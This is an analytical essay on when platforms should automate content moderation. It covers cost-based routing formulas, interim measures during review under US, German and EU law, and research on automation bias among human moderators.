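The directive binds federal agencies when they make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit. It does not bind platforms, and some federal bodies also fall outside it, including the Canada Revenue Agency, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of the amendments, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the scale and the requirement for a human decision at the upper levels. For the lower levels, it added that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system.

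A platform could use this scale too. Demoting an ordinary post for a day would be Level I, and removing it might be Level II. Disabling an account that has supported its owner for ten years looks like Level III. Deleting the only copy of footage of a killing would be Level IV, although the platform could lower that level by keeping a copy.

The scoring method is harder to adopt because it rates a whole system rather than individual decisions. A classifier that mostly removes spam could receive a low rating even if it occasionally silenced a candidate the night before an election. A platform would need to rate each type of restriction separately and give staff a way to identify exceptional cases.

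Reversibility also carries limited weight in the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, 52 of them from the section on impact. A system with all 52 points and none from the other sections would score 31%, which is Level II, where software may decide alone. A real system is unlikely to score this way, but the example shows how easily low scores in other sections can offset a severe impact. Under the tool's instructions, staff who do not know the right answer also choose the lowest-scoring one. A platform should do the opposite for reversibility, because not knowing whether it can undo a harm is a reason for caution.

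### A formula for routing cases

Canada's levels rank decisions by impact but take no account of how likely the software is to be right in a given case. A simple comparison of costs does. Let p be the chance that a post breaks the rule, H the harm of a miss, S the harm of a wrongful removal and r the cost of an accurate review, with all the harms and costs on one scale. Assume for now that the reviewer decides immediately and is always right. The platform has three options:

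- **Leave the post up.** This does harm H if the post breaks the rule, so the expected cost is pH.
- **Remove it automatically.** This does harm S if the post is allowed, so the expected cost is (1 − p)S.
- **Send it to a reviewer.** This costs r whatever the post turns out to be.

Review is the cheapest option when r is below both pH and (1 − p)S. The first condition means that p must be above r/H, and the second that p must be below 1 − r/S. The platform should therefore review a post when

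r/H < p < 1 − r/S.

Suppose H is 10, S is 5 and r is 0.5. The platform should review posts with p between 0.05 and 0.90, leave up those below 0.05 and automatically remove those above 0.90. The table gives the expected losses for four posts.

| Chance of a violation (p) | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 4.90 | 0.50 | Leave up |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 | Review |
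| 0.70 | 7.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.95 | 9.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Remove |

The lower end of the band depends on the harm of a miss, and the upper end on the harm of a wrongful removal. If a category of post becomes twice as dangerous, so that H rises to 20, the platform should start reviewing at 0.025. The threshold for automatic removal should stay at 0.90, because the harm to people whose posts are wrongly removed has not changed. In an emergency, this formula therefore justifies lowering only the review threshold, unless reviewers can no longer keep up.

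Nobody can measure H and S directly, but staff can agree on a ratio by asking how many wrongful removals they would accept to prevent one miss. The answer in this example is two. It should differ between policies, because missing a plan to attack a school is far worse than missing a scam advert.

### When fast restoration can replace prior review

Suppose the platform starts restoring posts within minutes and clearing any penalty, so that a wrongful removal does less harm. With H still at 10 and r at 0.5, the band changes as follows.

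| Harm of a wrongful removal (S) | Leave up | Review | Remove automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| 1 | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Below about 0.05 | Never | Above about 0.05 |

Reversing mistakes well can therefore replace some of the review done before decisions take effect. A platform with a limited budget may protect users better by spending part of it on quick restoration, especially for minor restrictions that do little damage in an hour.

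But the same calculation allows far more wrongful removals. When S is 0.5, the software removes a post that has only a 10% chance of breaking the rule, so nine out of ten such removals are mistakes. Each mistake may do little harm, but someone whose permitted posts are repeatedly removed and restored may stop posting. The harm of one wrongful removal depends partly on how many others the same person has suffered, so a platform that sets S by considering each removal in isolation will set it too low.

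Restoration also helps only the people who get it. Suppose S is 1 for users whose posts are restored quickly and 5 for those who never appeal or never learn of the restriction. If half the users are in each group, the average S is 3, and the platform should still review posts up to a p of 0.83. Quick restoration for half the victims justifies only a small cut in prior review.

Appeals also need reviewers, which can cancel the saving from automatic removal. For a post with a p of 0.70 and an S of 1, automatic removal costs 0.30 and prior review costs 0.50. If 40% of the affected users appeal and a person decides each appeal at a cost of 0.50, the appeals add 0.20, and automatic removal then costs as much as prior review.

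Reviewers also make mistakes, which weakens the case for prior review. If they decide one case in ten wrongly, whether or not the post breaks the rule, the expected loss from each review is 0.5 plus a tenth of the harm at stake. With S at 5, the band in which prior review is worthwhile shrinks from 0.05–0.90 to about 0.11–0.73. Above 0.73, review no longer prevents enough wrongful removals to justify the effort and the additional violations that reviewers mistakenly leave up.

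Delay also narrows the band. Suppose reviewers are perfect, but a post stays visible while it waits and half the harm of a miss happens before a reviewer sees it. The band then runs from 0.10 to 0.45. A threat can do its damage while it waits for review, and queues grow when reviewers are scarce, so a platform that promises prior review without the staff to do it quickly may do worse than one that removes the riskiest posts automatically.

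Leaving a harmful post up can be as irreversible as wrongly removing a legitimate one. Once hostile strangers have copied a home address, even a fast removal cannot undo the exposure. The platform should lean towards human review before removal if only a wrongful removal would be irreversible, and towards immediate removal if only the harm from leaving the post up would be. If both would be irreversible, as with a post that may either expose a protected witness or report legitimately on a trial, it is worth paying for a skilled reviewer who is available at once.

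### Scores that cannot be trusted

The formula needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Engineers call a score calibrated if, for example, about 93% of the posts that score 0.93 break the rule. A model's scores can stop being calibrated when it is used on material unlike its training data.

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained a model to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia and applied it to Reddit. Only 58% of the Reddit comments it scored at 0.93 or higher were toxic. In the example with S at 5, the platform would remove all these comments without review because they score above 0.90. Since 42% of those removals would be wrong, they would cost an average of 2.1 each, while a review would cost 0.5.

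The team's remedy was conditional delegation, in which people decide in advance where to trust a model. A moderator searches past comments for a word, looks at how the model classified them, and writes a rule if the results seem reliable. The model can then act on a comment only if it contains the word and the model classifies it as toxic. The moderator can send everything else to a person or to another system.

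The researchers tested this with 240 crowdworkers, who each wrote at least ten rules without seeing figures on the model's accuracy. Some worked with Wikipedia comments and others with Reddit comments. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which flag every comment containing a given word. On Wikipedia, people and the model together did better than the model alone or the keyword rules. On Reddit, they did better than the model alone but not better than the keyword rules. Explanations of the model's predictions helped people find good rules faster.

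The model and the keyword rules are now outdated, but platforms can still use the idea behind them and decide where software may act alone by policy, language and type of post. A system might remove English spam automatically, for example, while a person checks every removal for hate speech in Maghrebi Arabic. The Reddit result suggests that human judgment about when to trust a model may not make up for the model's poor performance on unfamiliar material. Before relying on a model's scores, a platform needs to check them against a labelled sample of its own recent posts.

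The experiment measured precision and coverage within the rules people wrote, and assumed that moderators would ignore comments outside those rules. It therefore does not show how many reviewers a platform would need for those comments if it used delegation for routing.

### What Reddit moderators disagreed about

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities over the five years ending in November 2022. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions. Disputed cases made up 13.54% of moderation actions. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person acted last, and in 93% of these sequences a person approved a comment directly after a bot removed it.

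The 87% figure is uncertain because the paper also states that only 46% of the disputed material involved a bot at all, and does not reconcile the two figures. Still, bots clearly leaned more toward removal than people did in these disputes. When bots acted first, 95% of their actions were removals, while people who acted first approved the comment 69% of the time.

Many of the reversals corrected crude keyword filters. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its list of banned strings included "tren". Such mistakes are weak evidence of how often a modern classifier or language model errs. People disputed only a minority of the bots' actions. Bots took about 1.9 million actions, and disputes involving a bot contained fewer than 270,000 actions, including those by people. Moderators may have agreed with the bots' other actions or never looked at them.

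The subject of the disputes is more useful for routing. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment, suicide and brigading, in which users of one community descend on another, were also more common among disputed cases. Moderators rarely disagreed about spam or formatting. This supports using dependence on context as a criterion, since moderators have to guess a user's intent to identify trolling but not to check the length of a title.

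The researchers also estimated how well a language model could predict the final decision from a comment's text. Disputes in which people corrected a bot were easier to predict than ordinary undisputed decisions by people, so better software could probably have prevented many of them without prior review. Disputes between human moderators were harder to predict, so a reviewer's time is better spent on them, and perhaps a second reviewer's time is too.

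In 11,587 pairs of conflicting human decisions, the moderator who acted second had on average 51 days more experience than the first. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices. That may be right, but 51 days is a small gap, and the study treats the last action as the correct one, so it cannot show that the more experienced moderator's decision was better.

When the team asked six language models to decide cases, the best scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 where people disagreed. The measure combines precision and recall for both outcomes, and guessing would score about 0.50. The team concludes that better models may not be enough for such cases. That goes further than the evidence, because the models saw the community's rules and the comment but not the conversation around it, and all six were small or older models. The sample is also narrow, consisting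 mainly of political and controversial communities that chose to publish their logs.

### Starting points for common decisions

For a platform without good estimates of H, S and p, the criteria suggest some reasonable defaults.

| Restriction | Main consideration | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a copy of a known child abuse image | No context makes it acceptable, and delay harms the victim | Immediate removal, with later review |
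| Removing spam or a badly formatted post | Mistakes are cheap to undo, and moderators rarely disagree | Software decides |
| Removing nudity that may be medical or educational | Purpose determines whether the rule allows it | Prior review if the text or account suggests an exception |
| Removing suspected trolling or harassment | Intent is unclear, and moderators often disagree | Prior review by an experienced moderator |
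| Disabling an established account | The owner may lose income, contacts and old photographs | Prior review, or a temporary freeze if the account is causing harm now |
| Removing a post about tomorrow's vote or protest | Restoration may come too late | Prior review within the hour |

These defaults should change as evidence comes in. If reviewers approve nearly every removal the software proposes in some category, either the software has become good enough to act alone or the reviewers have stopped looking carefully. The platform has to find out which before it ends human review for that category.

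### EFF's position in 2020 and 2026

EFF has long argued for more human review than platforms want to provide. In April 2020, when the pandemic had sent many moderators home, York and McSherry (2020) argued for EFF in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* that automation could not adequately replace a human in the loop, because it could not read nuance and barely worked in some languages. EFF asked platforms to commit publicly to restoring and expanding human review after the crisis.

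EFF also credited two companies with limiting the damage their software could do in the meantime. YouTube said it would issue strikes, which are formal penalties against an account, only when it had high confidence that a video broke the rules. Twitter said it would suspend accounts temporarily but not ban them permanently. In terms of the formula, Twitter was keeping S low while p was unreliable, which is a sensible response to a sudden shortage of reviewers.

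By July 2026 EFF had accepted that automation would stay, and it now asks under what conditions companies should use automation. It says better models might reduce both excessive removal and disinformation, but considers this unproven. Its eight recommendations include regular audits for bias, particularly in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and prompt appeals decided by human moderators. It also urges lawmakers not to pass laws that in effect force companies to automate.

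EFF's recommendations leave some doubt about whether a person should review posts before a platform removes them. The first is that automated systems should help moderators, not replace them, for example by flagging posts for people to judge. Yet EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, civil-society standards for moderation that allow automated removal when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. A platform whose software accurately removes spam without human involvement would satisfy the Principles but arguably not the first recommendation.

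EFF's main challenge to a cost-based rule is its argument that automated mistakes fall disproportionately on journalists, activists, artists and marginalised groups. If so, a single average value for S understates the harm to the people most likely to suffer it. A platform can partly correct for this by setting a higher S, which widens the review band, for the kinds of speech and the languages in which its software makes the most mistakes.

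Supporters of automation can answer that human reviewers also have biases and blind spots, and that Meta's newer systems made fewer mistakes than its review teams in an early test. Where software is more accurate than the available reviewers, prior review adds cost and may add errors. EFF's case for prior review is strongest where a reviewer knows the language and can see the surrounding conversation, but the software lacks that knowledge and context.

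## Deciding what happens while review is pending

When a platform sends a case to a reviewer, it has to choose what people see until the reviewer decides. For news and campaign speech, this interim choice often matters more than the reviewer's decision, because a post may be restored only after the debate or vote is over.

A simple model shows how much the delay can cost. Suppose interest in a post halves every T hours, and the platform hides the post as soon as it appears and restores it d hours later. The share of the audience lost is

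1 − 2^(−d/T).

If interest in a news post halves every six hours, the post loses 94% of its audience when it is removed for 24 hours. A repair guide whose readership halves every 30 days loses about 2%. Delay can also harm victims of abuse. If interest in an abusive post halves every six hours and the platform leaves it up during a day-long review, 94% of its potential audience sees it before the review ends. These half-lives are invented, and a post can revive when someone well known shares it, but a day-long review is clearly too slow for some posts and fast enough for others.

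### The options and their costs

| Interim measure | Cost to the speaker | What a possible victim still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | None | The full harm until the decision |
| Add a label or warning screen | Some readers turn away, and the label may suggest guilt | Most of the exposure, with some context |
| Reduce its reach | Lost audience, often without the speaker's knowledge | Views by followers and anyone with the link |
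| Restrict it in one country | Lost audience in that country | Views from abroad, and copies that travel back |
| Suspend the account | Loss of all posting, including on unrelated subjects | Often the old posts, unless the platform hides them too |
| Remove the post | Lost audience everywhere | Copies that others have already made |

The cost comparison used for routing cases also works for the wait, with p again as the chance that the post breaks the rule. Let h be the harm a violating post does if it stays up throughout the review, and s the harm of hiding a permitted post for the same period. The platform should remove first when ph is greater than (1 − p)s, which means when

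p > s/(h + s).

Reducing a post's reach is often a poor compromise. If a platform cuts a post's views by 80%, and the harms to the victim and the speaker depend only on the number of views, the expected harm is 0.2ph + 0.8(1 − p)s. This always lies between the expected harms of leaving the post up and removing it, so one of those two will be at least as good. A partial measure is worthwhile only if the share of the victim's harm it prevents is larger than the share of the post's value it takes from the speaker. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and h and s are both 4. Leaving the post up and removing it each have an expected harm of 2. A label that prevents 40% of the harm to the victim and takes away 10% of the post's value to the speaker has an expected harm of 1.4.

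### *Freedman v. Maryland* and the brief restraint

American courts faced this problem with film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them, although it exempted newsreels. Freedman, a Baltimore exhibitor, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may require advance submission only with three safeguards:

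- **Burden on the censor.** The censor must prove that the film is unprotected speech, and must either license it or go to court within a specified brief period.
- **A brief restraint.** Until a court rules on the merits, any restraint may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
- **A prompt final ruling.** The procedure must assure a quick judicial decision, because even a temporary refusal may discourage an exhibitor.

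Maryland had none of these. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six to win the case. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, but this did little for exhibitors who could not afford to sue or had missed the best time to show the film. Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Chicago's procedure was also too slow because it allowed 50 to 57 days before the city went to court.

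*Freedman* limits governments, so it does not bind a platform that enforces its own rules. A platform could still copy the design by making every automatic restriction expire after, say, 24 hours unless a reviewer confirms it. The user would benefit without having to appeal or even know about the restriction. But the rule works only with enough reviewers. If a backlog builds up, harmful posts will return unreviewed, or staff will confirm restrictions without looking at them properly.

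### Restoration after a copyright counter-notice

US copyright law lets a private claimant get a post removed before a court has considered the claim. A platform that promptly removes a post after receiving a formal copyright notice keeps its protection from liability for its users' infringement. The user can then send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the claimant and restores the post 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the claimant first reports that it has sued to stop the infringement.

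As in *Freedman*, the person who wants the restriction to last has to go to court. But the claimant gets at least two weeks of removal without proving anything, and nobody has to examine the merits during that time. The platform can restore the post sooner, but then it loses the procedure's protection against the copyright claim. The user must also supply a name and address and accept a federal court's jurisdiction, which may deter an anonymous critic from contesting even a baseless notice.

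### Germany's rule for presumably lawful uploads

Germany largely reversed this order in its 2021 copyright platform law, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), which implements Article 17 of the EU Copyright Directive. When a platform uses automated blocking, it must keep "presumably permitted" uses online until it has decided any complaint about them. An upload qualifies if it meets three conditions:

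1. It contains less than half of the other person's work.
2. It combines that material with other content.
3. It either makes only minor use of the work or carries the user's flag that the law permits the use, for example as quotation or parody.

Minor use means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image, and it must earn the user only a trivial amount, if anything. Whole images can qualify despite the first condition. If the filter would block a longer extract during upload, the platform must let the user flag it as lawful. If the filter detects the extract only after upload, the upload counts as permitted for 48 hours, even if the user hasn't flagged it.

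The platform must tell the rightsholder at once that the upload is online. The rightsholder can complain, and an impartial person must decide the complaint within a week. Until then, the platform is not liable for the infringement. Afterwards, it owes damages only if it was at fault in how it handled the complaint, though a court can still order it to take the upload down.

Trusted rightsholders have an exception, which critics call the "red button". If a person working for the rightsholder has checked the upload and declares that the presumption is wrong and that continued display would significantly harm the work's commercial use, the platform must block the upload immediately and keep it blocked until it decides the complaint. The law also lets rightsholders exclude live sport and other first showings from the presumption until the showing ends, since a football match loses much of its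 commercial value within two hours.

A platform must temporarily withdraw privileges from rightsholders who repeatedly press the red button wrongly and from users who repeatedly apply false flags.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (2021) notes that lawmakers weakened the protection for users between the first draft and the final text. They lowered the limits for minor uses, turned a copyright exception into a presumption, and added the red button. It also criticises the requirement that platforms pay authors for parodies, because a platform can avoid paying by blocking doubtful cases. Platforms therefore still have a financial reason to take an upload down, even though the interim rule removes much of the legal risk of leaving it online.

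### Advance notice for news outlets

The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) protects news outlets by delaying restrictions on their content. According to ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, a very large platform must notify a recognised outlet before removing or demoting the outlet's content, in principle allow 24 hours for a reply, and give the outlet's appeals priority. These safeguards have been available since August 2025. ALIA points out that they do not prevent removal. If the outlet's reply fails to persuade the platform, the platform can remove the content while the appeal is pending.

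The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) cover the mechanism that outlets use to identify themselves to platforms. The guidelines describe the safeguards as applying when a platform moderates content under its own terms and conditions, so the safeguards probably don't cover copyright claims. Breton (2024) likewise told the European Parliament, in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, that the advance-notice rule does not apply when platforms act under certain other legal obligations.

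Both industry and civil society groups have criticized the privilege. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, warned that people posing as news outlets could spread harmful content for 24 hours before a platform could act. EDRi's *The EU Media Freedom Act's suspension period for content moderation* describes the same delay as forced hosting that could erode public trust in the media. The risk depends largely on how well platforms check who counts as an outlet. However, 24 hours' notice keeps a news story available for most of its useful life, which a quick appeal after removal cannot do.

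### One film clip under three laws

Suppose a campaigner posts a one-minute parody on Monday 2 March 2026, ahead of a local vote on Sunday 15 March. The parody contains a 20-second clip from a feature film, and the studio objects on Tuesday 3 March.

In the United States, the studio sends a copyright notice and the platform removes the video that day. The campaigner's counter-notice arrives on Wednesday 4 March. If the studio does not sue, the platform should restore the video between Wednesday 18 March and Tuesday 24 March, counting business days from 5 March. That is after the vote, even though the campaigner has not lost the dispute.

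**In Germany**, the studio gives the platform a reference file, and the filter finds the clip on 3 March. The clip is 20 seconds long, which is too long to count as minor use, but the video stays online for 48 hours anyway. The campaigner flags it as parody on 4 March. The studio complains on 5 March, and the platform must decide by 12 March. The video stays online throughout, unless the studio is a trusted rightsholder and uses the red button.

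A copyright claim would probably not trigger the safeguards in the **European Media Freedom Act**, so suppose instead that a recognised news outlet posted the video, and the platform objected on 3 March under its own rule against graphic violence. The outlet has until 4 March to reply. If the platform rejects the reply, it can remove the video that day, and the outlet has to appeal.

The table assumes that whoever posted the video eventually wins.

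| Design | When the video is visible | Visible in the week before the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| US counter-notice | 2–3 March, then again from 18–24 March | No |
| German law, ordinary rightsholder | Continuously from 2 March | Yes |
| German law, red button used on 5 March | 2–5 March, then again from 12 March at the latest | Perhaps only the last few days |
| European Media Freedom Act, reply rejected | 2–4 March, then again after a successful appeal | Only if the appeal succeeds in time |

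If the studio were right, the German rule would have given the public up to ten days of access to an infringing clip. That is a modest loss for most films, and the law requires the platform to pay the author for the use.

### Different rules for posts and accounts

On 29 July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on Facebook's removal of a user's post as hate speech (III ZR 179/20). It held that Facebook could set rules stricter than the criminal law, but only if its terms promised to inform users of a removal at least afterwards, give the reason, and reconsider after hearing their side. The terms also had to promise the same steps before suspending an account, except in narrowly defined cases. Facebook's terms made no such promises, so the court held them invalid and ordered Facebook to restore the post.

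Treating posts and suspensions differently makes sense because a post can spread while its author prepares a reply, whereas a suspension mainly prevents future posts. A suspension also silences the user on every subject, including those unrelated to the alleged violation. Someone using an account to send threats is an obvious candidate for the exception. The DSA similarly requires platforms to give a warning before suspending users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. But it does not generally require platforms to restore a post while a complaint is pending, and it sets no fixed deadline for deciding the complaint.

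Less visible account restrictions need prompt notice too, as the Amsterdam court held when X hid Danny Mekić's account from search.

### The Take It Down Act

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the depicted person's consent, including realistic AI-made fakes. The person, or someone authorised to act for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, within 48 hours at most, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

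The removal provision does not require a platform to notify the person who posted the image, accept a counter-notice or offer an appeal. It also protects a platform from claims over a good-faith removal when the facts suggest unlawful publication, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up in good faith has no matching protection, so removing the image is safer for the company. A platform can still offer its own appeal, and in the EU the DSA's complaint rules may require one.

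The removal duty is also broader than the Act's criminal offence. For images of adults, the offence excludes matters of public concern, but the removal provision has no such exception. EFF argues that this breadth threatens free expression and due process. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an analysis from the association of US state attorneys general (NAAG), notes that the Act has no safeguards against false or malicious complaints. Someone could, for instance, file a request to suppress a newsworthy photograph or a lawful adult performer's work.

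A platform has to act only on valid removal requests. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal provision, tells platforms in its business guide to inform requesters that they have removed the content "or if not, why", so it expects some refusals. The guide does not advise platforms to keep the person who posted the image informed.

Enforcement began on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) had written to 15 companies the week before, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, and it opened a website for complaints. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The day after enforcement began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. In September, the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform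 that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have sued a platform under the removal provision so far.

The Justice Department has acted more forcefully against websites devoted to such images, seizing several that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

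### When to remove first and when to leave up first

The earlier removal condition, p > s/(h + s), helps explain why different cases need different defaults. The harms below are invented, but the order is plausible.

| Disputed post | Harm if it wrongly stays up (h) | Harm if it wrongly comes down (s) | Remove first if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate image, allegedly posted without consent | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
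| Threat that names a person and a place | 20 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Allegedly false campaign claim on the eve of a vote | 4 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Parody containing a film clip | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

The case for removing intimate images before review is strong because they spread quickly, viewers can save them, and no later decision can make people forget them. The person who posted the image usually loses little by waiting. Even a 48-hour delay may be far too long for the victim. If interest in an image halves every six hours, more than 99% of its views occur within that time. A platform would protect victims better by hiding the image as soon as it receives a plausible request, then using the 48 hours to check the claim. The poster would also have a chance to object before the removal became permanent.

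Credible threats justify the same approach, but the platform has to distinguish a threat from a report of one. A journalist who posts a screenshot of a death threat may be trying to warn people. If the screenshot shows the target's address and the software can hide just that part, doing so would protect the target and leave the report visible.

Leaving a post up during review makes more sense when money can compensate the complainant but the speaker can't regain lost time. Copyright disputes often fit this description. A film studio can recover damages or a licence fee later, but a campaigner whose post is removed before an election can't get that time back. Disputed political speech should also stay up during review because even trained reviewers disagree about it. In a 2024 Oversight Board case, Meta's software had flagged a news video 45 times. The video showed a Pakistani politician telling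 parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. One reviewer found a violation and another did not, and Meta's experts and the Board both concluded that the post could stay. Removing it during the review would have hidden a parliamentary speech during a political crisis.

Leaving a post up during review gives a poster who expects to lose a reason to prolong the case, and taking it down gives the complainant the same reason. A fixed deadline limits what either side can gain, as does barring people who repeatedly make false claims. The platform can also watch for complaints that cluster just before a vote or a product launch, and send those to a reviewer first.

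## Making human review more than a formality

Sending a case to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can change the outcome. Suppose software removes a charity's post about the safe dosage of a street drug because it resembles a dealer's advert. The reviewer needs to see the whole post, the conversation around it and the account's history, since a drug's name and a quantity alone look like an offer for sale. The reviewer also needs the current rule with its exceptions, and must know the language well enough to understand slang, because a machine translation may repeat the misreading that caused the removal. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to restore the post and clear the penalty, since a reviewer who can only recommend this to a busy supervisor has little influence.

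All this takes time. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 professional Snapchat moderators, who took an average of 18 seconds to judge a text post. That may be enough time to recognise a slur, but not to open the charity's page and read the thread.

Reviewers with too little time can also hand their work to a language model without anyone noticing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports on a survey of reviewers for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Of 732 reviewers whom the conference had barred from using a language model, 165 (22.5%) said they had used one anyway. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed workload and time pressure. If moderators do the same, a platform will report reviews as human when a language model did them.

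Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the software without being penalized or given extra work. Grading them on how often they match the software encourages them to agree, and so does requiring a written justification only when they overrule it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of extra work on 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures, whether wrong or right. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra work and 66% without), but participants missed more of the AI's errors. A platform can avoid this bias by making agreement and disagreement take equal work.

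### Five purposes and five jobs

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what role that person should play. They list nine possible roles, five of which matter most in moderation.

| Purpose | What the job needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | A skilled reviewer who forms a view before seeing the software's verdict | Quotas, or a screen that leads with the verdict |
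| Giving reasons | Someone who knows the rule and what the software relied on | Stock phrases from a menu |
| Respecting dignity | Someone who reads the user's side and answers it | A reviewer the user never hears from |
| Bearing responsibility | A named manager who can change a threshold or switch the system off | Blaming a junior moderator |
| Slowing the system | Someone who must approve large or unusual actions | Targets that reward speed |

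One person can rarely do all five jobs. A moderator who spends 18 seconds on each post judges 200 an hour and has no time to answer each user's arguments. Someone whose job is to slow the system may not need to read posts at all. A platform could require an engineer's approval before a new classifier removes more than 10,000 posts in an hour, and the engineer would mainly need the power to refuse.

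Holding moderators responsible can even make them less likely to catch errors. Moderators who expect blame for restoring a dangerous post, but none for failing to restore a permitted one, will confirm doubtful removals. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Responsibility therefore belongs with the people who set the thresholds.

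Griffin and Stallman would have staff oversee the system instead of deciding every complaint. They doubt that moderators who work in poor conditions do much for anyone's dignity. This is a fair criticism of most first-line review, but a platform could still employ a smaller, better-paid group to hear appeals against account closures.

### When people defer to software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias appears to be stronger or weaker depending on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Experiments on moderation also give mixed results.

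The most reassuring evidence comes from a study of Snapchat moderators. Each judged 2,400 posts, a third without any explanation, a third with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words marked and labelled. The researchers planted errors among the explanations. A tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth broke one but came with a wrong explanation. Neither kind of explanation measurably lowered accuracy, even on the planted errors, and moderators were 1.3 seconds faster per post when the words were marked. None of the moderators was a new hire, and most said they consulted the standard explanations only when in doubt. The study covered only hate speech in English text, so its findings may not apply to video or to unfamiliar languages.

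People without that experience seem easier to mislead. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 2026) asked 450 members of the public in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggestion from an AI assistant, with a reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. Each assisted participant received correct help with one illegal post and misleading help with another.

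| Display | Right choice when the AI was right | Right choice when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 87% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

The five-point difference when the AI was right may be due to chance, but the 28-point difference when it was wrong is not. If both figures are taken at face value, the two displays do equally well when the AI is right about 86% of the time, and the balanced display does better when the AI is right less often. Software usually refers its least certain cases to people, so the balanced display may suit reviewers even if the software's overall accuracy is well above 86%. When the AI was right, people took longer with the balanced display, a median of 236 seconds against 204. The balanced display did not make people more lenient. When the AI favoured an overly broad law, 92% of those who saw both sides chose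 a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference may also be due to chance.

Good advice can also reduce human bias. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese platform for local businesses. Unaided participants tended to side with the merchant when, for example, the merchant offered compensation or cited a legitimate claim. Advice labelled as coming from an AI weakened most of these biases but strengthened a few. The researchers based the advice on real moderators' judgments and made sure it was good, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject bad advice.

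In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants checking emissions tables caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the rules to detect, even though the rules were on the screen. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Emissions tables are very different from social media posts, but mistakes in moderation often involve applying a rule, such as deciding whether nudity is medical, so the 31% is the more worrying figure for a platform.

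In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output helped people check facts in AI-written sentences. On the cases where the fact-checker was least confident, showing only its search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when its verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the verdict along with the AI's reasoning or confidence made people less accurate than those working without the AI when the verdict was wrong. In a later round with more practised participants, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy overall.

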